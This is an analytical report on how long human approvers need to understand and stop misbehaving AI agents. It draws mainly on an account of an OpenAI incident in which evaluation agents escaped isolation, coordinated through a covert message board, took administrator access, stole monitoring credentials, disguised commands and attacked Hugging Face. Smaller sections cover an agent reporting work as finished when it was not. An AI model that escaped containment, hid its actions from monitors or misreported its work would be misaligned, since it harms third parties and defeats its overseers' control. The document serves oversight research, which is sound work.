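In Wolter and colleagues' main study, 48 people each held one spoken conversation with an AI, about planning something or reflecting on a hard week. Half saw the topic stack and half saw an ordinary chat transcript. After two or three minutes, a game of noughts and crosses took over the screen without warning for at least a minute. The researchers timed how long people took to speak again afterwards. They then used a language model, without telling it which display each person had seen, to judge whether the person had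 continued the same topic.

The topic stack did not reliably change how quickly or easily people resumed, or how much they remembered. With both displays, people almost always returned to the topic they had left. The study could detect only large differences, so the stack may still have a modest benefit.

People may have needed little help. The conversation was short and had paused during the interruption, so the last message usually showed where they were. In a small pilot study, one person said they had looked at the last topic, another had looked at the assistant's last message, and two had asked the assistant. An engineer can't rely on the last line of a log in the same way, because an agent may have written thousands of lines since she last looked.

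### A stricter test of a successful return

Most of these experiments measure the time until a person acts. In *Omo*, Hapuarachchi and Edwards (2026) plan a study that would instead test whether people understand an AI agent's work when they return to it.

The software Omo gives each piece of agent work a fixed place on the screen, which is a room in Minecraft in one version and a desk in a programming environment in the other. The agent keeps running while its user is away, so the work may have changed when she returns, but its surroundings look the same. Hapuarachchi and Edwards hope that a familiar place will remind people of what they meant to do there.

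A planned study will compare Omo with a list of clearly named sessions and with a flat layout where everything stays in the same position. All three will give participants access to the same terminals, instructions and changes, so any difference should come from the place itself. Participants will learn several small projects, leave, and come back after a short break and again the next day. By then, an agent will have asked a question, made an incomplete fix or changed something unexpected.

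Participants will pass only if they can say what the work was meant to achieve, what has changed and what the agent should do next. A participant who types a command within two seconds but misunderstands the situation would fail, even though her resumption lag would be very short. The researchers will record unsafe instructions separately.

This is close to the test of an informed decision, but an approver should also be able to say what the agent will probably do next if it continues, and what the downsides of each option are. If she is new to the run, she must first find out what the agent's instructions were.

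The study has no results yet. Hapuarachchi and Edwards use Omo for their own work but say they have no evidence that it helps anyone else. They point out that moving into a new room can cause forgetting, and that a familiar desk might make someone feel she understands work she has not checked.

### When the agent summarises its own work

None of the experiments above gave people a summary written by a system whose conduct was in question. An engineer investigating an agent may work from such a summary, because the agent's own report is often the quickest account available.

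An agent's report can be wrong even if the agent doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Hapuarachchi and Edwards describe someone who asks an agent to keep line breaks in both the preview and the exported PDF of a worksheet. An hour later the agent reports that it has finished, but it has fixed only the preview. The diff shows that the PDF export still needs fixing, which the report doesn't mention. Status labels can mislead too. In one of their own screenshots, Omo's label still reads "working" after the agent has finished.

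Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. The fact-checker in Momeni and Hoeber's system compares each claim in a summary with its cited source, so it can catch unsupported claims but not events that the summary leaves out. For example, an agent that broke out of its test environment might write that it "retried the download through another server". That could be true and correctly cited, but an engineer reading the summary still wouldn't learn that the server was outside the permitted network.

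The agent may also not know it did anything wrong. If nobody told it where the boundary was, it can't report crossing it. So even an honest agent can leave out the fact the decision depends on.

A separate AI model could write the summary from the logs instead. The agent would then not control the wording, but it may still control the evidence. If the logs consist largely of the agent's own messages and explanations, the second model may just repeat the agent's account. The summary is more independent if it draws on records that the agent could not write or delete, such as those kept by the network equipment.

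The engineer would do better to look first at a short timeline built from such records, with each event linked to its raw entry. She could then read the agent's account with some idea of what it should contain, much as the incoming shuttle controllers read the logs before questioning their predecessors. If the network records show three outside connections and the agent mentions one, she will know that it left out the other two.

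The engineer may also want to ask the agent questions, since it may be the only source for why it acted as it did. This is riskier than questioning a colleague, because a message to a running agent can trigger further actions. The terminal may also be showing a request for approval instead of the agent, and an engineer who types "yes, explain that" could approve the action she was asking about. Because of this second risk, Omo places a drafted instruction in the terminal but does not submit it.

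## The OpenAI incident of July 2026 as a record of decision delays

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion is a rare record of what people knew when they had to decide what to do about misbehaving AI agents. It gives the time of many of the agents' actions to the minute but is much vaguer about the staff who responded.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the agents in isolated environments without direct internet access. But the agents got software packages from a shared service called Artifactory. Agents learned to leave each other messages there, and later to reach the internet through it.

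### The advice of June 27

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using this improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI does not explain what the team did with the information.

A month later, on June 27, the security alert about agents probing the network led responders to an ExploitGym evaluation. They worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network. On-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop.

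The responders understood a good deal by this point, but they apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the evening before. By June 29, the agents could also run their own commands inside the service. According to OpenAI's account, staff first found evidence of the administrator access on July 5.

The report omits the time of the June 27 alert and the length of the investigation, so readers cannot tell whether the responders were rushed. It is also unclear who decided that the evaluation could continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, on-call staff "determined" that it could. OpenAI uses the word "advised" and does not name anyone who received the advice or had the authority to reject it.

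### The restart on July 7

Late on July 4, the agents overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. Staff restoring it the next day noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. They found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken administrator-level control. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 UTC, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. They also blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators.

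OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident detection and response still did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. This is puzzling because Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had cleared the board by July 6. The accounts could both be true if the messages disappeared when staff rebuilt the service, or if the people who deleted them did not tell the leaders.

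OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7, believing it had fixed the problem. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8 and had a new message board that afternoon.

The repair would have been a sensible response to an ordinary intruder, who loses access when a company closes the way in. But the agents that built the second board had trained during the weeks when the first one existed. Someone who knew this might have predicted that the agents would look for a replacement. The leaders knew what had broken but lacked the information to project what the agents would do next.

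OpenAI's later account fits this explanation. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* states that OpenAI first understood the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security issue. The company later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. A security team can repair a flaw and move on, but if the cause is the model's own behaviour, the next run may find another flaw.

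### Whether the June advice was reasonable

The on-call staff's decisions can reasonably be defended. ExploitGym tasks involve attacking software, so people would expect them to set off security alerts. The probing the staff were investigating was inside OpenAI's research environment, and the company would have lost some results by stopping the run. The staff also had no precedent to go on, since OpenAI describes the later attack as the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation.

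However, the responders already knew that agents were moving through the network and using a message board nobody had meant to give them. Containment had already failed in both respects, whatever the agents did next. Others at the company had seen agents reach the internet in May, although the on-call staff may not have known.

The staff also had options between stopping the run and leaving it alone. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes a critic who argues that the security team clearly knew the agents were exploiting Artifactory but did not add enough monitoring to catch further exploits. This criticism is stronger than the complaint that they let the run continue, because they could have monitored the agents more closely without interrupting the evaluation.

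The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives a harsher reading in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. He writes that OpenAI staff saw the message board more than once and decided not to halt work or tell their superiors. The published facts show that work continued and that leaders did not know about the board, but not that anyone decided to keep it from them. A warning might have gone to the wrong person, or a team might have thought the board too unimportant to mention.

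Mowshowitz also objects that the report contains none of the employees' reasoning. Without it, readers cannot properly apply the test of an informed decision. The responders could say, at least in outline, what was happening, but nobody outside the company can tell whether they had considered what the agents would probably do next or the consequences of being wrong.

Stopping that one run would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from evaluations launched after the July 7 restart. OpenAI would also have had to change the conditions of later runs. Given what the staff knew, the advice to let the run continue seems defensible. Failing to monitor it much more closely is harder to defend, since heavy activity in Artifactory then continued for a week until the service failed. The July 7 restart is the hardest to defend, because OpenAI had by then confirmed an administrator-level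 compromise.

### Five and a half hours on July 19

The agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI did not notice. Separate activity against its own systems finally caught its attention. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of accounts associated with Artifactory. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes later. OpenAI lists what happened during that interval.

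| Time (UTC) | Time since the alert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | Agents had stolen access tokens and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool |
| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | They had full control of a machine on which Artifactory ran |
| 16:35 | 4 h 32 min | They started a privileged process in OpenAI's cloud, and soon afterwards opened a copy of a machine's disk |
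| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | They created an administrator account on Artifactory |
| 16:50–17:00 | 4 h 47 min to 4 h 57 min | They took over part of a live test environment that other agents were connecting to |
| 17:34 | 5 h 31 min | They solved one of the tasks they had originally been given |
| 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Responders began stopping the runs |

At some point that day, agents also created network connections that could have exposed part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet.

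The stolen credentials for the monitoring tool are especially worrying for anyone trying to understand such an incident. OpenAI does not report that agents used them to interfere with the tool. But a responder who knew about the theft would have had to ask whether she could still rely on the tool's alerts, and whether an absence of alerts still meant that nothing was wrong.

A pause within two and a half hours of the alert would have come before every gain in the table. It might not have stopped all the harm, because the agents must already have had some access to set off the alert.

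The 5 hours and 34 minutes can't be treated as a reorientation time because the report doesn't state when a person first read the alert. 12:03 UTC was 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. People knew about the problem for the whole period if someone read the alert at once, but for only 2 hours and 37 minutes if nobody looked until 8 a.m. there. OpenAI does not explain where its on-call staff were.

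The alert also did not show which evaluation was responsible. Staff connected it to ExploitGym later, so part of the time went on working out what to stop. They may then have needed more time to carry out the decision, since OpenAI had no company-wide tool for halting evaluations. An entry for 17:11 records that processes and storage created by the agents were deleted, but it is unclear from the entry whether staff or agents deleted them. If staff did, they were already acting 26 minutes before they began stopping runs.

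The figure is also not a reliable upper limit, because people can stop a run before they understand it. On July 19, nobody at OpenAI yet knew that these evaluations were connected to Hugging Face.

### Making the connection and finishing the shutdown

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

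On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them in response to its own break-in. It had also found OpenAI's Artifactory address and the same outside storage account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that this exchange is how OpenAI discovered its agents were responsible. About nine days had passed since the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

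Each company had evidence that the other needed. OpenAI's staff might have become suspicious sooner if they had searched their own records after July 16, but Hugging Face had the information that confirmed the link.

The shutdown took much longer than the first decision to stop. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages. The account created at 16:48 on July 19 remained until 00:55 on July 20, more than seven hours after staff began stopping runs.

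By July 23, staff had reported that everything using that family of research models was shut down. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model most responsible for the attack, along with models derived from it. On July 29, staff shut down another version from the same family that they had found after the earlier report. So someone approving a shutdown also needs to know whether the list of what is running is complete.

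### Four different delays

The incident contains at least four kinds of delay, which need different remedies.

| Delay | Clearest example | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Late detection | OpenAI learned on July 20 about an attack that began on July 11 | Strong: both dates are known |
| Missing context | Leaders did not know about the message board when evaluations restarted | Strong: OpenAI acknowledges it |
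| Unclear authority | On-call staff gave advice on June 27, but nobody is named as the decision-maker | Indirect |
| Slow reorientation | Some part of the gap on July 19 | Weak: no one timed it |

Late detection accounts for the largest share of the delay. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the evaluation. Even an approver who could understand any situation within a minute could not have helped until someone contacted her.

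Missing context caused the harm on July 7. The leaders had more than a day between opening the incident and restarting the evaluations, far longer than the 30 minutes staff now have to rule out a false alarm, but they didn't know about the board, which was the most important fact. More time would have helped only if they had used it to find the people who did know.

The evidence that authority was unclear comes mostly from OpenAI's remedies. The company has promised to clarify who may make decisions in such incidents, which suggests that staff had not always known. But no published account shows that anyone wanted to stop a run and lacked permission.

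Responders probably needed considerable time to understand what was happening on July 19, because the alert was obscure and several groups of agents were active. However, OpenAI has published nothing that separates that time from the time they spent waking up, logging in, consulting each other or carrying out the stop.

### How long a fuller understanding took

An outside investigation gives some idea of how much there was to understand. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They published their findings on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

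They concentrated on July 7 to 13. In that period, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. Reading them at ten seconds each would take over eight days without a break. Someone following the board live at that pace would also have fallen behind, because she could have read 360 items an hour while the agents posted an average of more than 500.

The investigators also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

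Even with this help, they misunderstood some things for weeks. They first thought that "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a phase of one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, more than two weeks after they started, they learned that it was an agent's name, usually referring to one that had organised much of the others' work.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had got their answers. They had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks within hours of setting up the board. A responder who thought they were stealing answers might have expected them to stop once they had some.

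METR also found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of their commands, always on a small scale, so that the transcript showed one command when the agent had run another. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both findings can be true if the logs accurately recorded a misleading command, in which case an approver could read an unaltered log and still be wrong about what the agent had done.

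The six days are a poor estimate of how long an approver needs. The investigators wanted to explain how and why hundreds of agents had cooperated, while an approver considering a pause may need to know only that agents have crossed a boundary and that pausing is safe. The investigators also could not time the responders, because OpenAI's own investigation process was outside the scope of their work.

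Harder decisions, such as whether it is safe to restart, require a deeper understanding of the situation. OpenAI gave itself time to develop that understanding by taking a much larger holding action. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in mid-August.

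OpenAI was still learning about the consequences in late September. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), a news report from that time, describes a continuing review of the models' past activity that had already led OpenAI to notify dozens of outside parties. On September 25, OpenAI added that some agents had sent out training and evaluation data while using other companies' services. Nobody deciding on July 19 could have fully described the consequences of letting the agents continue.

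### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing incident response plan. The procedure will define which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, which people saw in May and June. It will also specify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Naming someone to approve restarts could have helped on July 7 if that person had also heard what the earlier responders had found.

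Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored its staff's use of its most advanced models and its main training runs. By mid-August, it required monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

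OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after this system detects concerning activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so up to an hour could pass before anyone is expected to pause a run.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but a page stops an agent only if the people who receive it decide to act, and on June 27 they did not.

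The 30-minute rule might have changed that outcome. Responders had traced the June alert to real activity, so it was not a false positive. Under the current rule, they would be expected to pause, provided the monitoring system gave the alert the highest priority. The rule helps because staff no longer have to foresee an attack before they act.

OpenAI was building a system to terminate runs automatically when pages went unanswered. It would have helped on July 19 if the alert went unread, but not on June 27, when people did respond.

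Later announcements describe further automation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, lists four automated layers of monitoring followed by a human response. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November 18, monitoring covered all internal uses of models with tools.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that work now halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. When a person orders a research workload to stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. If that works as described, almost all the remaining delay in a pause ordered by a person will come from noticing the alert, understanding the situation and deciding what to do.

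## Estimating how long an approver of an AI incident needs

Nobody has timed approvers making informed decisions about AI incidents. A company that has to set a deadline or staff a rota can still make a rough estimate by giving a low and a high time for each stage between the page and the action.

### Adding up the stages

| Stage | Low | High | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the page, leaving other work and logging in | 5 min | 30 min | Borrowed from software operations |
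| Finding the right run | 1 min | 15 min | Assumed |
| Perceiving, understanding and projecting | 5 min | 75 min | Assumed |
| Choosing | 1 min | 15 min | Assumed |
| Carrying out the decision | 1 min | 30 min | Low value from OpenAI, high value assumed |
| Total | 13 min | 2 h 45 min | |

The values in the first row come from Google's *Being On-Call*, which gives typical response times for engineers who keep online services running. These engineers agree to be ready to work within 5 minutes of being paged for a time-critical system, and within 30 minutes for a less urgent one. Both values are targets rather than measured times, and an engineer who sleeps through a page will take longer.

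The third row is the reorientation time. The low value might suit an engineer who built the evaluation and receives an alert naming the agent, while the high value might suit a newcomer faced with confusing evidence.

A little outside evidence supports this range. Shift updates in shuttle mission control and nuclear plants took 10 to 15 minutes among people who already knew the system. *The complete SRE terminology guide*, from the software vendor incident.io, says engineers spend 15 to 30 minutes searching logs and asking what has changed, but this is a sales claim rather than a measurement. Drivers' takeover times don't measure understanding, so they don't help here.

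The low value in the last row reflects OpenAI's target of stopping a research workload within 35 seconds of the order. The high value allows for a company without a tool for doing this. Neither value includes the time needed to clean up afterwards.

An approver is unlikely to hit the high value at every stage by chance, but slow stages tend to occur together, since a newcomer who is still groggy from sleep will probably be slow at all of them. In a middling case, an approver might take 10 minutes to answer and log in, 3 to find the run, 20 to understand it and 2 to choose, for a total of 35. That is 5 minutes more than OpenAI gives its staff to rule out a false alarm, though doing so takes less understanding than making an informed decision.

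The 5 hours and 34 minutes on July 19 are far outside the range, but some of that time may have passed before anyone read the alert.

### Why the average is misleading

Suppose that half of all approvers need more than 20 minutes to reorient themselves, and that their times follow a log-normal distribution with a log standard deviation of 0.8. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the times form a bell curve, so most times are fairly short and a few are very long. Both numbers are illustrative assumptions. The share of approvers who are ready after t minutes is then:

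share ready = Φ(ln(t / 20) / 0.8)

Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations from its centre. For 10 minutes, z is ln(0.5) / 0.8 = −0.87, and 19% of the curve lies below that point.

| Time since she first looked | Approvers who are ready |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 19% |
| 20 minutes (the median) | 50% |
| 27.5 minutes (the mean) | 66% |
| 60 minutes | 92% |
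| 75 minutes | 95% |

If a company set its deadline at the mean, a third of its approvers would have to guess, pause or miss the deadline. The slowest 5% would need more than 75 minutes.

The estimate depends heavily on the log standard deviation, and there is no data on it for approvers. With the same median, the slowest 5% would need more than about 45 minutes if the log standard deviation is 0.5, and more than 144 minutes if it is 1.2.

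Brooker (2026) gives a similar example for software outages in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*. If the median recovery takes 30 minutes and one in a hundred takes ten hours, the mean is just over an hour. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, uses the log-normal distribution for convenience and doubts that it describes recovery times particularly well. Davidovič's simulations in *Incident Metrics in SRE* showed that mean recovery times are a poor basis for decisions about incidents.

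Brooker also points out that the outages customers experience are longer than the operator's average suggests, because customers are more likely to encounter a long outage than a short one. The same applies to an agent that keeps working while an approver catches up. In the example above, the slowest 21% of reorientations account for half of all the waiting time, so an agent that acts at a steady pace would take half of its unsupervised actions during those incidents.

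### One person with several alerts

An approver who is responsible for many agents may also have to finish one investigation before she can start the next. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied this problem with drones. Earlier researchers had estimated how many robots one person could supervise from two quantities:

capacity = neglect time / interaction time + 1

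Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably by itself. Interaction time is how long a person takes to work out what is wrong with it and fix it. The number of robots one person can handle is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus 1. The division gives the number of other robots they can attend to in turn while one runs unattended, and the 1 counts the robot they have just dealt with.

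This assumes that she always turns to a robot the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell added the time it spends waiting:

capacity = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone's waiting time has two parts. It may wait in a queue while its operator deals with another drone, or it may wait because the operator has lost situation awareness and has not realised that it needs help.

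Cummings and Mitchell measured these times by having 12 people supervise four simulated drones on strike missions. Interactions averaged 81.5 seconds, waits in the queue 35.0 seconds, and waits due to lost awareness 263.7 seconds. Including the waits lowered the estimated capacity by 36–67%, depending on how the software supported the operator.

The longest of these times measures how long a problem went unnoticed. Cummings and Mitchell recorded it when a drone needed attention but the operator was doing nothing. Reorientation was instead part of the 81.5 seconds of interaction. They could not time reorientation separately because cursor movements showed which drone the operator was working on, but not when the operator understood its problem.

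The 36% reduction occurred with the most automated version, in which drones armed and fired automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. In another version, the computer recommended ways to spread out the workload. Some operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. A monitoring tool that suggests too many things to look into could distract an approver in the same way.

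The formula can be applied to an engineer whose agents each run for four hours between alerts, on average. If each alert takes her 30 minutes to understand and resolve, and nothing ever waits, she can supervise nine agents:

240 / 30 + 1 = 9

If each alert also waits 20 minutes before she notices it and 10 minutes in a queue, she can supervise five:

240 / (30 + 30) + 1 = 5

Nine agents would keep her busy every minute of her shift. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Five agents would occupy her for half the shift, which is more realistic.

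If better paging let the approver notice alerts after 5 minutes instead of 20, her capacity would rise to about six agents, the same gain as from cutting 15 minutes off each investigation.

Even the lower figure is an upper limit, because the formula treats the agents as independent. Agents that cooperate, as OpenAI's did, may set off several alerts at once. If three arrive together and each takes her 30 minutes, she will not start on the third for an hour.

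### How nuclear regulators allow for slow decisions

Nuclear regulators have mostly tried to avoid relying on quick human decisions. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a plant's safety systems to start automatically after a fast-developing fault and to need no human help for about 30 minutes. According to ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the 30 minutes begin when the plant alerts its operators that protection is needed. If the operators would need longer to detect the fault, diagnose it and plan a response, the plant's safety case can't rely on them to act until that longer time has passed, and it must show that they would still finish in time.

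Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which ONR quotes, suggests minimum times of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

The 30 minutes is based on the reasoning that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet know what is going on. ONR states that it does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which would differ from one event to another, so it is not a measured reorientation time.

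A nuclear plant has to stay safe for 30 minutes even if its operators do nothing. OpenAI's limit is also 30 minutes, but it allows an agent to keep running while staff investigate. The closest AI equivalent of the nuclear rule would be to pause the agent automatically when the alert goes out and let the approver decide whether to resume it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has objected when plants replaced automatic actions with human ones, or shortened the time people had to act, without good evidence. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes a change at the Salem plant in New Jersey. After a small coolant leak, operators would have had 11.3 minutes to switch the emergency cooling to another water supply, which took more than ten manual steps. The plant had tested crews on this, but its simulator could not reproduce the worst case, in which a valve failed to close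 automatically. An AI company that tests its approvers only on clear alerts would have the same gap in its evidence.

Even response times that look official may rest on little evidence. In 1995, an advisory committee warned the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission against relying on an industry standard for operator response times, because nobody had made the standard's technical basis available for review. The standard's successor, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), sets out methods for calculating and validating the times.

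Simulator results show why a single time limit can't guarantee a correct diagnosis. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Some Insights for Assessing Diagnosis Error Probabilities of Operators in Advanced MCRs*, collected results from licensed crews in realistic simulators. They counted how many crews failed to reach the right decision in the time available. For several time limits, the results include one task that every crew managed and another that most or all of them failed:

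| Time available | Crews that failed an easier task | Crews that failed a harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| 32 minutes | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 100 minutes | 0 of 7 | 9 of 9 |

The two 4-minute tasks were probably both the simple order to close a valve described in *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016). A valve was stuck partly open. Its indicator correctly showed it open for half the crews, none of whom failed, and wrongly showed it closed for the other half.

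Nuclear analysts often use a log-normal curve to estimate the chance that a crew has not yet diagnosed a fault, so there is a precedent for the approver example. Kim and colleagues' updated curve puts the chance of failure after 100 minutes at less than 0.01% under ordinary conditions, but all nine crews failed one of the 100-minute tasks. Such a smooth curve can't account for evidence that misleads everyone. An approver reading a log in which an agent has disguised its commands might understand the incident no better after two hours than after ten minutes.

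### Whether a pause needs less understanding

The approver may need less time than these estimates if she can pause the agent. She doesn't need to know why it contacted an outside address to see that it shouldn't have, so she could skip most of the reorientation in the stage-by-stage estimate. She might take 5 minutes to log in, 1 to find the run, 2 to confirm that the alert refers to it and 1 to pause it, for a total of 9 minutes.

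ONR accepts a version of this argument, giving the example of a crane driver who might reasonably have to respond in less than 30 minutes. The driver is already at the controls, only a few things can go wrong, and the right response is always to stop. An approver is rarely so well prepared, but the choice can be just as simple if pausing actually stops the agent, causes little disruption and can be reversed. These conditions usually hold for an evaluation that saves its progress regularly and affects nothing outside its test environment.

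ONR also holds that operators may start a safety system early but should not be able to switch off one that is responding correctly to a fault. Similarly, an AI company could let anyone on call pause an agent but require an informed decision to resume it.

The argument is weaker when stopping does harm. A crane's load can usually hang where it is, but an agent stopped halfway through changing a company's payment system might leave the system unusable. The approver then has to know what the agent is doing and what depends on it before she can tell whether a pause is safe. In some cases she could take a smaller step, such as blocking the agent's internet access while it finishes.

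A pause may also fail to stop what the agent has started. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work for AI agents, especially after irreversible actions. One administrator account that OpenAI's agents had created stayed in place for hours after staff began stopping the runs. An approver who believes the pause has given her more time may investigate slowly while the damage continues.

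Frequent false alarms also use up reviewers' attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that asks for approval more often can be less safe, because each request leaves less attention for any dangerous action that comes later. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar point, and adds that reviewers can become overloaded long before anything visibly goes wrong. Pausing first does not prevent the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe, because an engineer who has resumed nineteen harmless runs will be tempted to resume the twentieth without reading its logs.

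A justified pause gives the approver more time and removes most of the pressure, but she still has to understand the situation before the agent can safely resume. If a company paused 20 runs a day and each took the mean of 27.5 minutes to understand, its staff would spend more than nine hours a day deciding whether to resume them. A company that can't spare those hours will resume runs on weak evidence, and OpenAI's restart on July 7 shows that this can be the most damaging decision.

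### What should happen when nobody answers

If the approver is asleep or busy with another alert, the agent either stops or continues by default. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes the underlying choice as a balance between the cost of interrupting people and the risk of letting an agent act alone. A simple calculation can compare the two defaults:

expected cost of continuing = p × H

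expected cost of stopping = S + (1 − q) × p × H

Stopping the run is the better default when the loss from stopping it, S, is less than q × p × H. Here p is the probability that the alert is real, H is the harm a misbehaving agent would do before someone could decide, and q is the probability that stopping the run prevents that harm.

The figures in this table are invented. H is $1 million throughout.

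| Situation | p | S | q | Cost of stopping | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap pause that works | 5% | $2,000 | 100% | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| Cheap pause that works half the time | 5% | $2,000 | 50% | $27,000 | $50,000 |
| Stopping does serious harm | 5% | $100,000 | 100% | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Almost all alerts are false | 0.1% | $2,000 | 100% | $2,000 | $1,000 |

Stopping is the better default in the first two situations, and continuing is better in the last two. When a pause works and does little harm, small errors in the estimates would probably not change the conclusion. In the first situation, stopping is worthwhile if more than 0.2% of alerts are real. If the harm from an incident were only a tenth as large, that threshold would rise to 2%, still well below the assumed 5%.

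S should include the staff time needed to resume the run, which companies may forget because they pay for it later. In the last situation, improving the alerts would probably be better than letting agents run on, since the few real incidents would still cost $1 million each.

If harm builds up steadily, H depends on the mean delay, even though the mean poorly predicts when a particular approver will be ready. At $1,000 a minute, the reorientation times in the earlier example would add $27,500 to the expected harm of a real incident, whereas using the median would give an estimate of only $20,000. But if much of the harm comes from a single irreversible step, such as publishing stolen data, the average delay matters less than whether the approver decides before that step.

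A company can set different defaults for different actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action of an agent on a long task, and recommends matching human intervention to each action's risk and reversibility. An agent could stop by default before sending data outside the company and continue by default when rearranging backed-up files.

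Whoever launched the run is usually best placed to estimate what would be lost by stopping it. They should record that estimate and the chosen default before the agent starts, because they may not answer when paged.
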